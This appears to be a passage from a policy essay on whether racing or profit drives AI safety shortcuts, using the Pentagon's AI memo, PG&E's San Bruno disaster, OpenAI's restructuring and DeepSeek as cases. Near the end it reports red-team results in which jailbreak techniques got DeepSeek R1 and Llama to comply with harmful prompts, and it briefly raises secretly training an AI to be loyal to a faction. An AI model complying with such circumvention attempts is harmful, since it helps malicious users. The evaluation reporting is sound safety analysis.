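Forethought, a research organisation, agrees that a single Western project would reduce racing between Western developers, but thinks the benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the project could compete with one another, and regulation could restrain companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits that a merger would end. Companies look for faults in their rivals' systems, publish safety research to appear more responsible, and may build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

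A national project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. China might respond by combining its own laboratories, which could cancel out any American gain. A large government project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive than several companies. If politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it hard to pause at the critical moment, however large their lead. A single project might be easier to protect from spies, but it would attract more determined ones.

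Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. With several companies, experts at one have the knowledge and motive to expose misconduct at another, and customers get access to advanced AI because the companies need to sell it. A single project would have less reason to share its best systems, and it would be closely tied to the government. A small group inside it might find it easier to stage a coup, for example by secretly training the AI to be loyal to them. The government could withdraw any checks and balances it promised, whereas companies have to compete.

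The organisation's best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good, but it stresses that this is very uncertain and calls its analysis a rough research note. The note is most useful for showing that public ownership and merging the laboratories need separate arguments, since a government could do either without the other. Public ownership would reduce pressure from shareholders, while a merger would reduce competition between domestic rivals. An international project might reduce competition with foreign rivals as well. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* discusses that idea and includes a draft treaty, though such a project would concentrate power even further unless its members could restrain one another.

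### Since the commission's recommendation

By late 2026 the United States had no national AGI project, and private companies still built its leading models. The government's Genesis Mission programme was developing a computing platform for science and technology, a different goal from the one the commission had recommended.

The language of racing has still become common. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a call by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, for measures to "slow geopolitical rivals". It also argues that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, an American crash programme meant to win the race might prompt China to start racing.

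American policy has moved towards caution as well as speed. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes an executive order and a national security memorandum, both from June 2026, as signs of a more careful attitude to advanced AI after a period in which companies faced relatively few restrictions. But both directives also aim to speed up the adoption of advanced models.

### The Pentagon's AI strategy

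The clearest official statement that speed should come before some kinds of safety is in a January 2026 memo from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Under the heading "Speed Wins", Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future. He wanted the department to treat imperfect alignment as a smaller risk than "not moving fast enough".

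Hegseth did not define alignment, but the natural reading is the one used in AI research, which is getting a system to pursue the aims its designers intend. He did not estimate either risk or limit his judgement to particular uses. The strategy's seven main projects range from AI tools for office work to software that helps plan campaigns and carry out strikes, and a badly aligned system would do much more damage in some than in others.

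Hegseth wanted the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. He set up a board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and told officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war. He also ordered them to eliminate "blockers to" a list of things that includes "test and evaluation and certification". He probably regarded testing requirements as one of the obstacles, since the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", although the order could literally mean removing obstacles to testing.

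The memo shows that an organisation with no shareholders can argue for accepting more risk because of a race. It does not show that the department has skipped any particular test. It also offers little direct evidence about how a government would develop a frontier model, because it mainly concerns how quickly the military adopts AI, and most of the models come from private companies.

The strategy also undermines the idea that government control would end domestic rivalry, because a government AI project that followed it would have internal races. Hegseth praised competition between small teams as the source of America's commercial lead in AI and wanted more of it inside the department. Officials are to track and rank AI projects by speed and impact, and base future funding mainly on measures of how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions.

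The national race creates a commercial incentive for AI companies. Hegseth made the ability to deliver new models within 30 days a primary criterion for buying them, so a company that wants to sell to the Pentagon has a reason to be quick even if it doesn't care whether America beats China. He also required contracts to permit "any lawful use" of the models, a demand that was central to the Pentagon's later dispute with Anthropic.

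June's more cautious directives do not seem to have changed the military's view of this trade-off. The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk* reports that the Navy has since adopted the same judgement about speed and alignment in its own AI strategy. By June, the department's central generative AI platform had 1.5 million daily users, up from 80,000 at its launch in December 2025.

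## PG&E's gas pipelines: profit without a rival

The biologists and the Soviet engineers raced without shareholders. Separating the two causes also requires the reverse case, a company that neglects safety for profit even though it has no competitors. Without one, a defender of commercial AI could blame competition for every corporate shortcut and expect a monopoly to be careful. Choi and colleagues model a monopolist that skips tests for profit, but that company is hypothetical.

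Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), an investor-owned utility in northern California, comes close to a real example of a profit-seeking company without a rival. It had about 4.3 million gas customers, according to its *Annual Report* for 2011, and the California Public Utilities Commission regulates their rates. According to the commission's *Description of the September 9, 2010, San Bruno Gas Transmission Pipe Rupture*, three pipelines supplied all the gas used in San Francisco and on the peninsula to its south. PG&E owned all three, so a customer who distrusted its pipes could not get gas through another company's.

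### The San Bruno explosion

One of the three, Line 132, burst in a residential part of San Bruno, near San Francisco, on the evening of 9 September 2010. The gas caught fire, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, traced the rupture to a bad weld in its report *Pacific Gas and Electric Company Natural Gas Transmission Pipeline Rupture and Fire* (2011). When PG&E moved part of the line in 1956, it used six short pieces of pipe, five of which fell below the standards of the time. The seam of one was only partly welded, a flaw that was visible when the pipe was installed. The flaw grew over the decades, until poorly planned electrical work at a PG&E terminal raised the pressure and the seam gave way.

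PG&E then took 95 minutes to stop the gas. The NTSB's letter to the company, *Safety Recommendation* (2011), describes two mechanics who came in unasked and left to close the valves by hand before anyone had officially sent them.

PG&E lacked basic information about the pipe it had buried. *Modified Presiding Officer's Decision Regarding Alleged Violations by Pacific Gas and Electric* (Wetzell, 2015), a draft ruling by an administrative law judge at the utilities commission, describes the company's records. PG&E's database listed the pipe as seamless, although no qualified American manufacturer made seamless pipe that wide when PG&E built the line. The database held only an assumed wall thickness for 42 per cent of Line 132 and named no manufacturer for 79 per cent. PG&E kept its leak records on paper in about 70 field offices.

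PG&E also used the wrong kind of inspection. An operator can send an instrument through a pipe (in-line inspection) or fill the pipe with water at high pressure to see whether it holds. PG&E relied mainly on a cheaper method, external corrosion direct assessment, which looks for corrosion on the outside of the pipe and cannot find a bad seam. In 2001 it expected cheaper methods to save about $150 million over ten years. It used in-line inspection for 54 per cent of the miles it assessed from 2005 to 2008, but only 13 per cent in 2009 and 2010. Wetzell found that PG&E had broken federal rules by not using a method that could detect seam defects.

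PG&E's *Integrity Management* (2012), part of its defence before the commission, argues that the company chose its inspection method properly and that experts could reasonably disagree about its risk model. PG&E also complained that its critics were relying on hindsight. That complaint has some merit for the weld, which PG&E said it had not known about, but less for the inspections. A 2008 budget document recorded that the company's gas engineers would strongly prefer in-line inspection for its higher-stress pipelines, but that this was "not financially viable at current funding rates".

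The NTSB also blamed the regulators. State and federal rules had exempted existing pipelines from pressure tests that would probably have exposed the defect, and the commission had failed to notice how poor PG&E's inspection programme was.

### What PG&E collected and what it spent

After the explosion, the commission's safety staff hired Overland Consulting to audit PG&E's gas transmission and storage business. Harpster, who managed the audit, gives the corrected results in *Rebuttal Testimony of Gary Harpster* (2012).

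| | Authorised | Actual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance, 1997–2010 | $1,021 million | $981 million | $40 million less |
| Capital spending, 1997–2010 | $1,733 million | $1,616 million | $117 million less |
| Revenue, 1999–2010 | $5,286 million | $5,530 million | $244 million more |
| Average yearly return on equity, 1999–2010 | 11.2% | 14.3% | 3.1 points more |

Harpster calculated that PG&E took in $435 million more than it needed to earn its allowed return. More than half of that surplus was extra revenue. Only about $191 million came from keeping costs below the authorised level, and not all of those costs were for safety.

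PG&E disputed the spending figures. *Analysis of Actual Pipeline Expenditures*, by Brattle, the consultancy that testified for the company, found that spending had equalled or exceeded the authorised amounts. PG&E's expert witness put capital spending at $262 million above the authorised level. But the same witness calculated an average return of 14.6 per cent, so both sides agreed that the pipelines had been very profitable.

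Wetzell declined to choose between the two accounts. For every year but 2004, the commission had approved a settlement on rates without deciding how much PG&E should spend on each activity, so each side had to reconstruct the "authorised" figures. For 2004, the experts largely agreed that PG&E had spent about $70 million less than the commission had allowed, but even for that year PG&E's accounts did not separate safety spending from other operating costs.

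The ruling against PG&E's budgets therefore rests on other evidence. Wetzell asked whether the company had spent enough to be safe, regardless of how much the commission had authorised, and compared its budgets with what its own gas department had requested. In 2008 PG&E spent 30 per cent less than the department requested on its inspection programme, and budgeted 47 per cent less than requested for maintenance projects. Under a plan it abandoned in 2000, PG&E would have replaced 165 miles of transmission pipe by 2010, but it replaced 25.

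A refused budget request proves little by itself, because departments often ask for more than they expect to get. But PG&E's staff also warned in writing about the effects of the cuts. In a 2007 review, they wrote that "long-term reliable operation is jeopardized at the current level of funding", and in a 2008 review they predicted that the effects would be worst if PG&E deferred maintenance for several years running. They were writing about reliability more than explosions, but their warnings gave the company reason to expect trouble, which brings the cuts close to safety shortcuts in the full sense. Wetzell, the judge, described a culture "that valued cost-cutting and profit maximizing ahead of safety". He concluded that the budget cuts were unlawful from January 2008 until the explosion, but rejected the safety staff's claim that the violation went back to 1998.

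Some of the failure looks more like bad management than greed. Associated Press' *Audit* (2013) reports that a second study by Overland found PG&E had collected more than $50 million for the smaller pipes that bring gas to homes and businesses, but had not spent it on them. Overland could not say exactly where the money went, and blamed ineffective executives. The NTSB found some of the same faults in PG&E's handling of accidents in 1981 and 2008. Nobody has shown that the careless welding of 1956 had anything to do with profit.

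### How an unspent dollar becomes profit

The commission estimates the cost of running the pipelines over the next few years, adds a return for shareholders, and sets rates that should bring in the total. Until the next review, the rates do not depend on what PG&E spends. Suppose the estimate includes $20 million a year for maintenance and PG&E spends $15 million. Its customers still pay the same rates, and the other $5 million becomes profit before tax.

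This arrangement has a sensible purpose, which is to reward utilities for finding cheaper ways to do the same work. A utility keeps the savings for a while, and the commission can pass them on to customers at the next review. But savings from doing inspections less well look the same in a company's accounts as savings from doing them more efficiently.

Capital spending works differently because customers repay the cost of a new pipe over decades, with a return to shareholders. Cancelling a $50 million project therefore saves only a fraction of that each year, and in the long run a utility can earn more by building more. So the temptation to cut is greatest for maintenance and inspection, where PG&E made the cuts that Wetzell condemned.

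PG&E's revenue was not completely fixed. It was $92 million above the authorised level in 2001 and $74 million below it in 2003, and sales of gas storage services brought in much of the surplus. But skipping an inspection did not reduce revenue in any of those years, so the saving still went to profit.

The saving lasts until something breaks. In April 2015 the commission imposed a $1.6 billion penalty on PG&E, to be paid by its shareholders. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *CPUC Penalizes PG&E $1.6 Billion for Pipeline Violations* breaks this down into $850 million for pipeline safety improvements, $400 million in customer credits, a $300 million fine and about $50 million for other remedies.

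If PG&E had known the size of this penalty in advance and considered no other costs, cutting $5 million a year from spending would have been profitable as long as the cut raised the yearly chance of such an accident by less than about 0.3 percentage points (5 divided by 1,600). Compensation and a damaged reputation would lower that threshold. Still, a company can make many small cuts that each look worthwhile, particularly if it doesn't know the condition of its pipes well enough to estimate the risk.

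The criminal case added little to the cost. In August 2016, a federal jury found that PG&E had knowingly and wilfully broken pipeline safety rules between 2007 and 2010, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *PG&E Found Guilty Of Obstruction Of An Agency Proceeding*. It convicted the company on five safety counts and one count of obstructing the NTSB's investigation, in which PG&E had said that a policy it was following was an unapproved draft. The jury acquitted it on six other safety counts. Prosecutors first sought a fine of up to $562 million, which they called twice what PG&E had saved by illegally cutting safety programmes, according to the Consumer Federation of California's *PG&E Convicted Of Obstructing Blast Probe, Breaking Safety Laws*. That implies savings of about $281 million, a figure the jury did not rule on. KQED reports that the judge imposed $3 million, the most the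 law allowed once the claim for a larger fine had been dismissed. The judge also put PG&E on five years' probation under an outside monitor.

If the prosecutors' figure is right, the commission's penalty was nearly six times what PG&E had saved. Even so, the commission's president, Michael Picker, doubted that penalties worked on a company of that size, which had earned $1.6 billion in 2014 alone (Knickmeyer, 2015, *California regulators vote to penalize PG&E $1.6 billion for deadly gas pipeline*).

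The profit motive does not always lead monopolies to the same choice. Southern California Gas, another investor-owned utility, chose to rely mainly on in-line inspection, and PG&E knew in 2004 that Southern California Gas planned to inspect about six times as many miles this way as PG&E did. Measuring the effect of the profit motive would require comparing many investor-owned utilities with publicly owned ones, which also have tight budgets.

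### Competition for investors and bonuses

A sceptic could reply that PG&E had rivals for capital, because investors can put their money elsewhere. PG&E did need investors. Overland Consulting's *Financial Analysis of PGE Corporation* (2012) notes that senior managers planned to pay any fines by issuing new shares. The commission's safety staff pointed out that PG&E had paid dividends, bought back stock and awarded bonuses while cutting safety budgets.

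But the need for capital did not force PG&E to neglect its pipelines. Regulators set a utility's allowed return at a level meant to attract investors, and PG&E's pipeline business earned on average about three percentage points above that level.

More importantly, needing investors is different from racing. If a rival AI company postpones a release by two months, a company racing it has less reason to skip a test. But PG&E would have saved just as much by skipping inspections even if every other American utility had doubled its spending on them. Investors might have settled for a slightly lower return from PG&E if other utilities were earning less, but PG&E gained nothing by acting before anyone else.

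If every competition for funds counted as a race, almost every organisation would be racing. The structural genomics groups competed for grants, and NASA competed for a share of the federal budget. We could then no longer use racing to explain why some biologists rushed their work on important proteins while others took longer.

Bonuses are a harder case. The city of San Bruno argued that PG&E rewarded its executives for the share price and financial results and gave little weight to safe operation. A bonus for meeting a budget isn't a race, since every manager who meets the budget can have one, but managers inside a monopoly can still race each other if, for example, a promotion goes to whoever cuts costs the most. They would be competing to raise the owners' profit, though, and the owners could end the contest by rewarding something else without losing out to an outside rival.

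The objection is stronger for a company that, before it earns much, must raise huge sums from investors who are paying for a lead over its competitors. If the company lost its lead, it could also lose the money, so competition for capital becomes part of the race. PG&E was not in that position, because its customers had to keep paying.

### A single commercial AI developer

Suppose a merger or a long lead left only one company able to build the most capable AI. It would have no rival to beat, but it could still profit from neglecting harms to others, even if no regulator fixed its revenue. If the company stopped checking whether criminals were using its models for fraud, its costs would fall at once, and most of the victims would not be its customers.

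A company without rivals might take different shortcuts from one in a race. PG&E postponed work rather than rushing it. A lone AI developer could spend months testing a new model before releasing it, but still save money on work that outsiders seldom see, such as guarding the model against theft, monitoring its use or preparing for emergencies. Limiting the pace of development would not prevent those cuts.

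Removing a company's rivals would also remove one of its reasons to be careful. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model make their chatbots more reliable partly to win customers from one another. PG&E's customers could not leave even after the explosion, and people who depended on a single AI company would be in much the same position.

A monopoly would be easier to supervise in one respect, since strict rules could not make it fall behind a competitor. But PG&E already had a regulator that controlled its rates, and federal rules on how to inspect its pipes. It had the inspection programme those rules required, and the regulator failed to notice how bad the programme was. Inspectors at an AI company would have to check the work itself before an accident. The regulator could make PG&E's shareholders pay afterwards because the explosion destroyed one neighbourhood and left the company able to pay.

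## OpenAI: from nonprofit to for-profit, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started with a rival but no shareholders, the opposite of PG&E's situation, and took on investors a few years later. If nothing else had changed when the investors arrived, comparing OpenAI before and after would show how much the desire for profit adds to the effect of a race.

### A nonprofit racing Google

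In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. He therefore thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Altman proposed a nonprofit that would hold the technology for the good of the world. Its researchers would receive stock in Y Combinator, which would reduce their conflict of interest because the stock's value would not depend on what they built.

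*OpenAI email archives from Musk v. Altman* (Habryka, 2024) collects many of these emails, which became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI. They show that OpenAI was already competing before it launched. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day in December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later, Musk wrote that without the best people "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

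Yet the drafts of the launch announcement described OpenAI as "unencumbered by an obligation to generate financial returns". At this stage it resembled the moon programmes, because it was competing for influence over a powerful technology rather than financial returns. Its early record provides little evidence about safety shortcuts, though, because it had no product to sell and its best-known system played a video game.

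### Why the founders wanted investors

In June 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, explained to Musk why the laboratory needed far more computing power. A large cluster of computers had previously let Google run many experiments at once, but this advantage was modest enough that a university laboratory could keep up. Engineers had since learned to combine hundreds of processors in a single experiment. Sutskever estimated that the smallest cluster needed to compete had become 10 to 100 times larger. A month later he wrote that OpenAI should have the best AI results every year and that building AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware.

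Donors had given far less than that. According to Fortune (2024), Musk gave OpenAI less than $45 million while it was a nonprofit, and other donors together gave just over $90 million. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, reported in January 2018 that some of the people he had approached were willing to donate but very eager to invest.

OpenAI (2024) published these exchanges in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, as part of its defence against Musk. They also record a fight over control. In the summer of 2017 the founders agreed to create a for-profit company, and that autumn Musk asked for a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and to be chief executive. Sutskever and Brockman refused because they feared this could make him a dictator if OpenAI succeeded. Musk then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla, and left the board in February 2018 after telling his colleagues they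 were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

In the same email to Musk and Altman, Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had not objected earlier to Musk's control, a danger they took seriously, partly because of the money they expected to make. They had thought "our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This is rare evidence about the profit and racing motives inside a laboratory, because the race with Google was the same before and after they changed their minds.

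### The trial

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in 2024, after founding a competitor, xAI. He accused them of betraying a charity and enriching themselves, and asked the court to undo the company's conversion and direct more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm. The case went to trial in Oakland in April 2026.

The best-known evidence came from Brockman's private journal, where he wrote in the late summer of 2017, while weighing Musk's terms, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) also quotes a later entry in which he wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Brockman testified that a billion dollars would have made the effort worthwhile, according to Local News Matters. He had put no money into OpenAI, and his stake was worth close to $30 billion by the time of the trial.

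OpenAI published longer extracts from the journal in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) and argued that Musk had quoted it selectively. In a November 2017 entry, Brockman ranked a for-profit company with a suitable control structure first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and leaving to start something else third. A person who cared only about money would probably not have put a nonprofit second. But the same entry casts some doubt on how urgently OpenAI needed capital. Brockman wrote that it needed at most $150 million for 2018 and that more money would not yet make it move faster. The founders were planning for a shortage they expected but had not yet reached, although $150 million was already more than donors had given since the start.

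Witnesses from both sides described the pressure to keep up with Google. Altman testified that Musk wanted far more capital immediately after OpenAI's system beat a leading player of the video game Dota 2 in August 2017. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said most of his colleagues were sceptical of OpenAI's claims when Microsoft decided to invest. Microsoft was looking for its own way to compete with Google. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, concludes that the costs plainly limited OpenAI's options, but that it is still disputed how far profit drove the change.

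On 18 May 2026, the jury in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI took two hours to decide that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed and dismissed the claims as too late (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). So no court has ruled on whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its mission or why they changed its structure. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

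### One safeguard against racing and another against profit

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for precautions. It said that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

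OpenAI kept for itself the decision about which rivals were careful enough and close enough to success for it to stop competing. Until then, the charter committed it to staying at the cutting edge, on the grounds that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence. In effect, OpenAI planned to keep racing until a rival was close to success, when it would have the most to lose by stopping.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with a limit on what investors and employees could earn. OpenAI (2019) explained in *OpenAI LP* that it would need billions of dollars for computers and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment, and any further returns would belong to the nonprofit. Later investors would negotiate their own limits, which OpenAI expected to be lower. Board members with a financial stake could not vote on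 decisions where investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

Suppose an early investor paid $1 million for a claim to 0.1 per cent of the profits. The investor would reach the $100 million cap only once OpenAI had paid out $100 billion in total. If OpenAI then made another $50 billion, the investor's $50 million share would go to the nonprofit.

So the cap could not have affected most decisions about testing. If OpenAI delayed a model by a month and lost $1 billion in profit, the investor would lose $1 million, the same as in a company without a cap. The delay would cost the investor less only near the $100 billion mark.

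For extremely large prizes, however, the cap could weaken racing as well as profit-seeking. Suppose the winner would earn its investors 1,000 times their money, and the runner-up 200 times. With returns capped at 100 times, OpenAI's investors would receive the same amount either way. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, their enmity would be zero as far as money was concerned. The founders could still want to win for other reasons, and the cap would make no difference if the runner-up earned nothing.

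OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* presents the charter's promise and the profit cap as separate protections. The promise was meant to prevent racing late in AGI development, and the cap to keep the company from releasing something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited returns for investors. OpenAI evidently thought profit and racing were different enough to need separate remedies.

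### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI gave up the profit cap in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against the owners' financial interests. Investors and employees now hold ordinary shares. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the company, a stake OpenAI valued at roughly $130 billion in January 2026. OpenAI says the foundation controls the company, while Goldman writes that the nonprofit's board no longer has sole control.

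The cap may have disappeared at about the time it would have started to limit investors' returns. If OpenAI was worth $3 billion when it took its first investors, for example, the $852 billion valuation that O'Brien reports for 2026 is 284 times as much. Early investors' stakes would have grown less, because OpenAI had issued many new shares, but some investors could still have been approaching 100 times their money.

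Investors had pressed for the change. In 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could reduce it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the conversion on conditions. One condition requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. If the directors obey, this removes the profit motive from those decisions but not the pressure to race. A director who believes that a less careful company would otherwise reach AGI first could still vote to shorten a safety test and honestly say that the mission required it.

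The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 also no longer include its commitment to step aside for a safer project instead of racing it, according to Euronews (2026). In a blog post that month, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things, and argued for sharing the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. Sharing it might reduce the reward for developing AGI first, but it does not oblige OpenAI to step aside for another project.

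Some critics have emphasized OpenAI's removal of the word "safely" from its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that this happened around the time of the restructuring. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the 2024 version, in which the mission is only to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2018 charter put the mission in almost the same words, also without "safely", so the deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed.

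### Shorter tests

Two press reports describe OpenAI spending less time on testing. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that staff had felt pressure to finish testing GPT-4o, a model released that May, for catastrophic risks in one week. Employees complained that the company had planned its launch party before knowing whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the testing team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests but was not the best way to do them.

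The second report, an April 2025 Financial Times article about o3, cited sources who said that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days to release models quickly and keep its lead. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it was confident in its methods.

| Model | Released | Reported testing time | OpenAI's valuation at about that time | Prominent competing models |
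|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | About six months | $29 billion | Anthropic's first Claude |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | One week for tests of catastrophic risks | More than $80 billion | Newer Claude models, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 3, xAI's Grok |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers | $300 billion | Newer versions of these, and DeepSeek's R1 |

The testing times are not strictly comparable, because the figure for GPT-4 covers a broad programme of testing and the figure for GPT-4o covers one team's work. GPT-4o was also a smaller advance than GPT-4, so it may have needed less testing. Shorter testing counts as a safety shortcut only if it was expected to raise the risk. Some of OpenAI's testers evidently expected this, but the company says it did not.

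Even if both cases were shortcuts, a change of legal form does not explain them. OpenAI had the same capped-profit structure when it spent six months testing GPT-4 as when it spent a week testing GPT-4o. The 2025 conversion to a public benefit corporation came after all three models, so it did not cause the decline in testing, although the money OpenAI was trying to attract could have influenced testing earlier.

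### Why the record cannot separate the causes

OpenAI had the same legal form when it tested o3 as when it tested GPT-4, but it had more investors, more revenue and more competitors. Either the money or the competition could explain why the o3 tests were shorter.

Profit-seeking and competition grew together because ChatGPT's success convinced investors that the technology would pay and drew more companies into the market. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, both investors and competitors had doubted that it would. Karan Girotra, a Cornell Tech professor whom O'Brien interviewed, says that investing in AI was once a gamble but is now like building a factory for a product that people already want. More detailed data about OpenAI might not do much to separate the two causes, since each new success would still attract investors and rivals at once.

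The timing of a release can sometimes provide further evidence. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, and The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to go before Google. If so, competition with Google affected the date, and OpenAI might have tested the model for longer if the conference had been in June.

But this does not show why OpenAI wanted to get ahead of Google. Doing so could bring it customers, impress investors or satisfy executives who simply wanted to be first. According to Local News Matters, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who testified for Musk, said that the enormous economic value of AGI gives companies a reason to move first and may make safety a secondary consideration. If he is right, the pursuit of profit leads to racing and racing leads to shortcuts, so it makes little sense to ask which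 of the two was responsible.

### Does racing create profit-seekers?

OpenAI's history also suggests that racing can cause profit-seeking. On this argument, a laboratory at the frontier must buy more computing power for each new generation of models. Donors will not pay billions of dollars a year, but investors will if they expect a return. A laboratory that refuses investment falls behind. Eventually, only developers that can promise a profit remain at the frontier, even if none of their founders cared about money at the start.

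In December 2018, Musk told his former colleagues that raising several hundred million dollars would not be enough, because OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". OpenAI announced its capped-profit company less than three months later. If he was right, the profit cap looks like an attempt to take investors' money without taking on their motives. It lasted until investors made their largest commitments conditional on a new structure.

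If the argument is right, profit-seeking and racing can still exist separately, but a remedy that removes only one of them may not last. A law that turned OpenAI back into a nonprofit would probably take it out of the race while others continued, which resembles Shleifer's point about firms that try to behave better than their competitors. Slowing the race, however, would reduce the capital each laboratory needs and so weaken its investors' influence over it.

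Profit-seeking also drives the race. Investors supply billions because they expect the winners to make a great deal of money. If a tax or a strict profit cap on every developer reduced that expectation, they would invest less and the race might slow down.

The argument is incomplete, however, because not everyone who can pay for AI wants a return from the AI itself. Governments can pay, and Brockman's 2017 plan was for OpenAI to become a government project after a period as a company. Large firms can pay too. According to Fortune (2024), some of the technology companies then reported to be considering an investment in OpenAI probably cared more about staying close to it and securing access to its models than about an early financial return. A rich founder can also pay, as Musk did for a time at OpenAI. The race therefore favors developers that can find capital, and it favors profit-seekers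 only to the extent that profit-seekers supply that capital.

### DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory founded in 2023, provides the best test. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, also founded High-Flyer, a hedge fund that chooses its trades by computer. High-Flyer funded DeepSeek with its own money, and the laboratory took no outside venture capital until 2026, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*. DeepSeek still surprised the industry in January 2025 with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. It let anyone download R1 for free, which would be an odd choice if it were trying to make as much money as possible from the model.

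For about three years, DeepSeek competed near the frontier without investors who expected AI to make money. Its funding did come from profit-seeking, but through the hedge fund High-Flyer's trading in financial markets. Those profits did not depend on how soon DeepSeek released a model, so they gave the lab little reason to hurry.

That period ended in June 2026, when DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), including 20 billion yuan from Liang himself. TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a state AI fund among the other investors. The money was mainly for computing power, hiring and developing models. As the argument predicts, even a laboratory known for needing less computing power than its rivals came to need more than its founder's hedge fund could provide.

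DeepSeek's terms for investors fit the argument less well. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, where they have no voting rights and cannot withdraw for five years (The Decoder, *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*). Only the state fund invested directly and received a vote. Senior managers told potential investors that research would come before short-term commercial success (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). In July, Liang suspended a second round of fundraising, partly out of frustration that remarks he had reportedly made to investors had appeared online. He was able to do this because so many people wanted to invest.

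The second round had gone ahead by November and was much larger, at nearly $16 billion according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* describes company records from November, which show that the new investors hold 17.3 per cent of a company worth about $92 billion. DeepSeek has also begun preparing to sell shares to the public. Yicai Global writes that the market now wants commercial results to match the investment.

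DeepSeek's case supports the claim that the race forces laboratories to find outside capital, but not yet the claim that this capital turns them into profit-seekers. A founder in high demand can limit investors' influence, at least for a few years. OpenAI's founders hoped for something similar in 2019, and their arrangement lasted six and a half years. The second claim will look much stronger if DeepSeek raises its prices, keeps its models private or shortens its research projects after it sells shares.

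DeepSeek also shows that a laboratory without outside investors is not necessarily careful. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several of its models. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a version of R1 complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The US government sees DeepSeek as a leading company of a rival country, and the centre openly promoted American AI in its report, but other testers had also found R1's safeguards weak. In January 2025 researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it blocked none of them.

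DeepSeek had no outside investors when it built the models, so pressure from them cannot explain these results. The results may have come from a rush to catch up with American laboratories, a small safety staff, or a belief that the developer was not responsible for such misuse. In the same Cisco tests, 96 per cent of the prompts got past the safeguards of Meta's Llama 3.1, although Meta had shareholders and far more money to spend on safety.

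## Anthropic in 2026: revenue refused, a pause pledge dropped, shares sold

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026). Like OpenAI, Anthropic now has both investors and strong rivals, so its general record is not enough to separate the effects of profit-seeking from those of racing. But in 2026 it made three decisions that affected its income and its position in the race in different ways.

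### The Pentagon's terms

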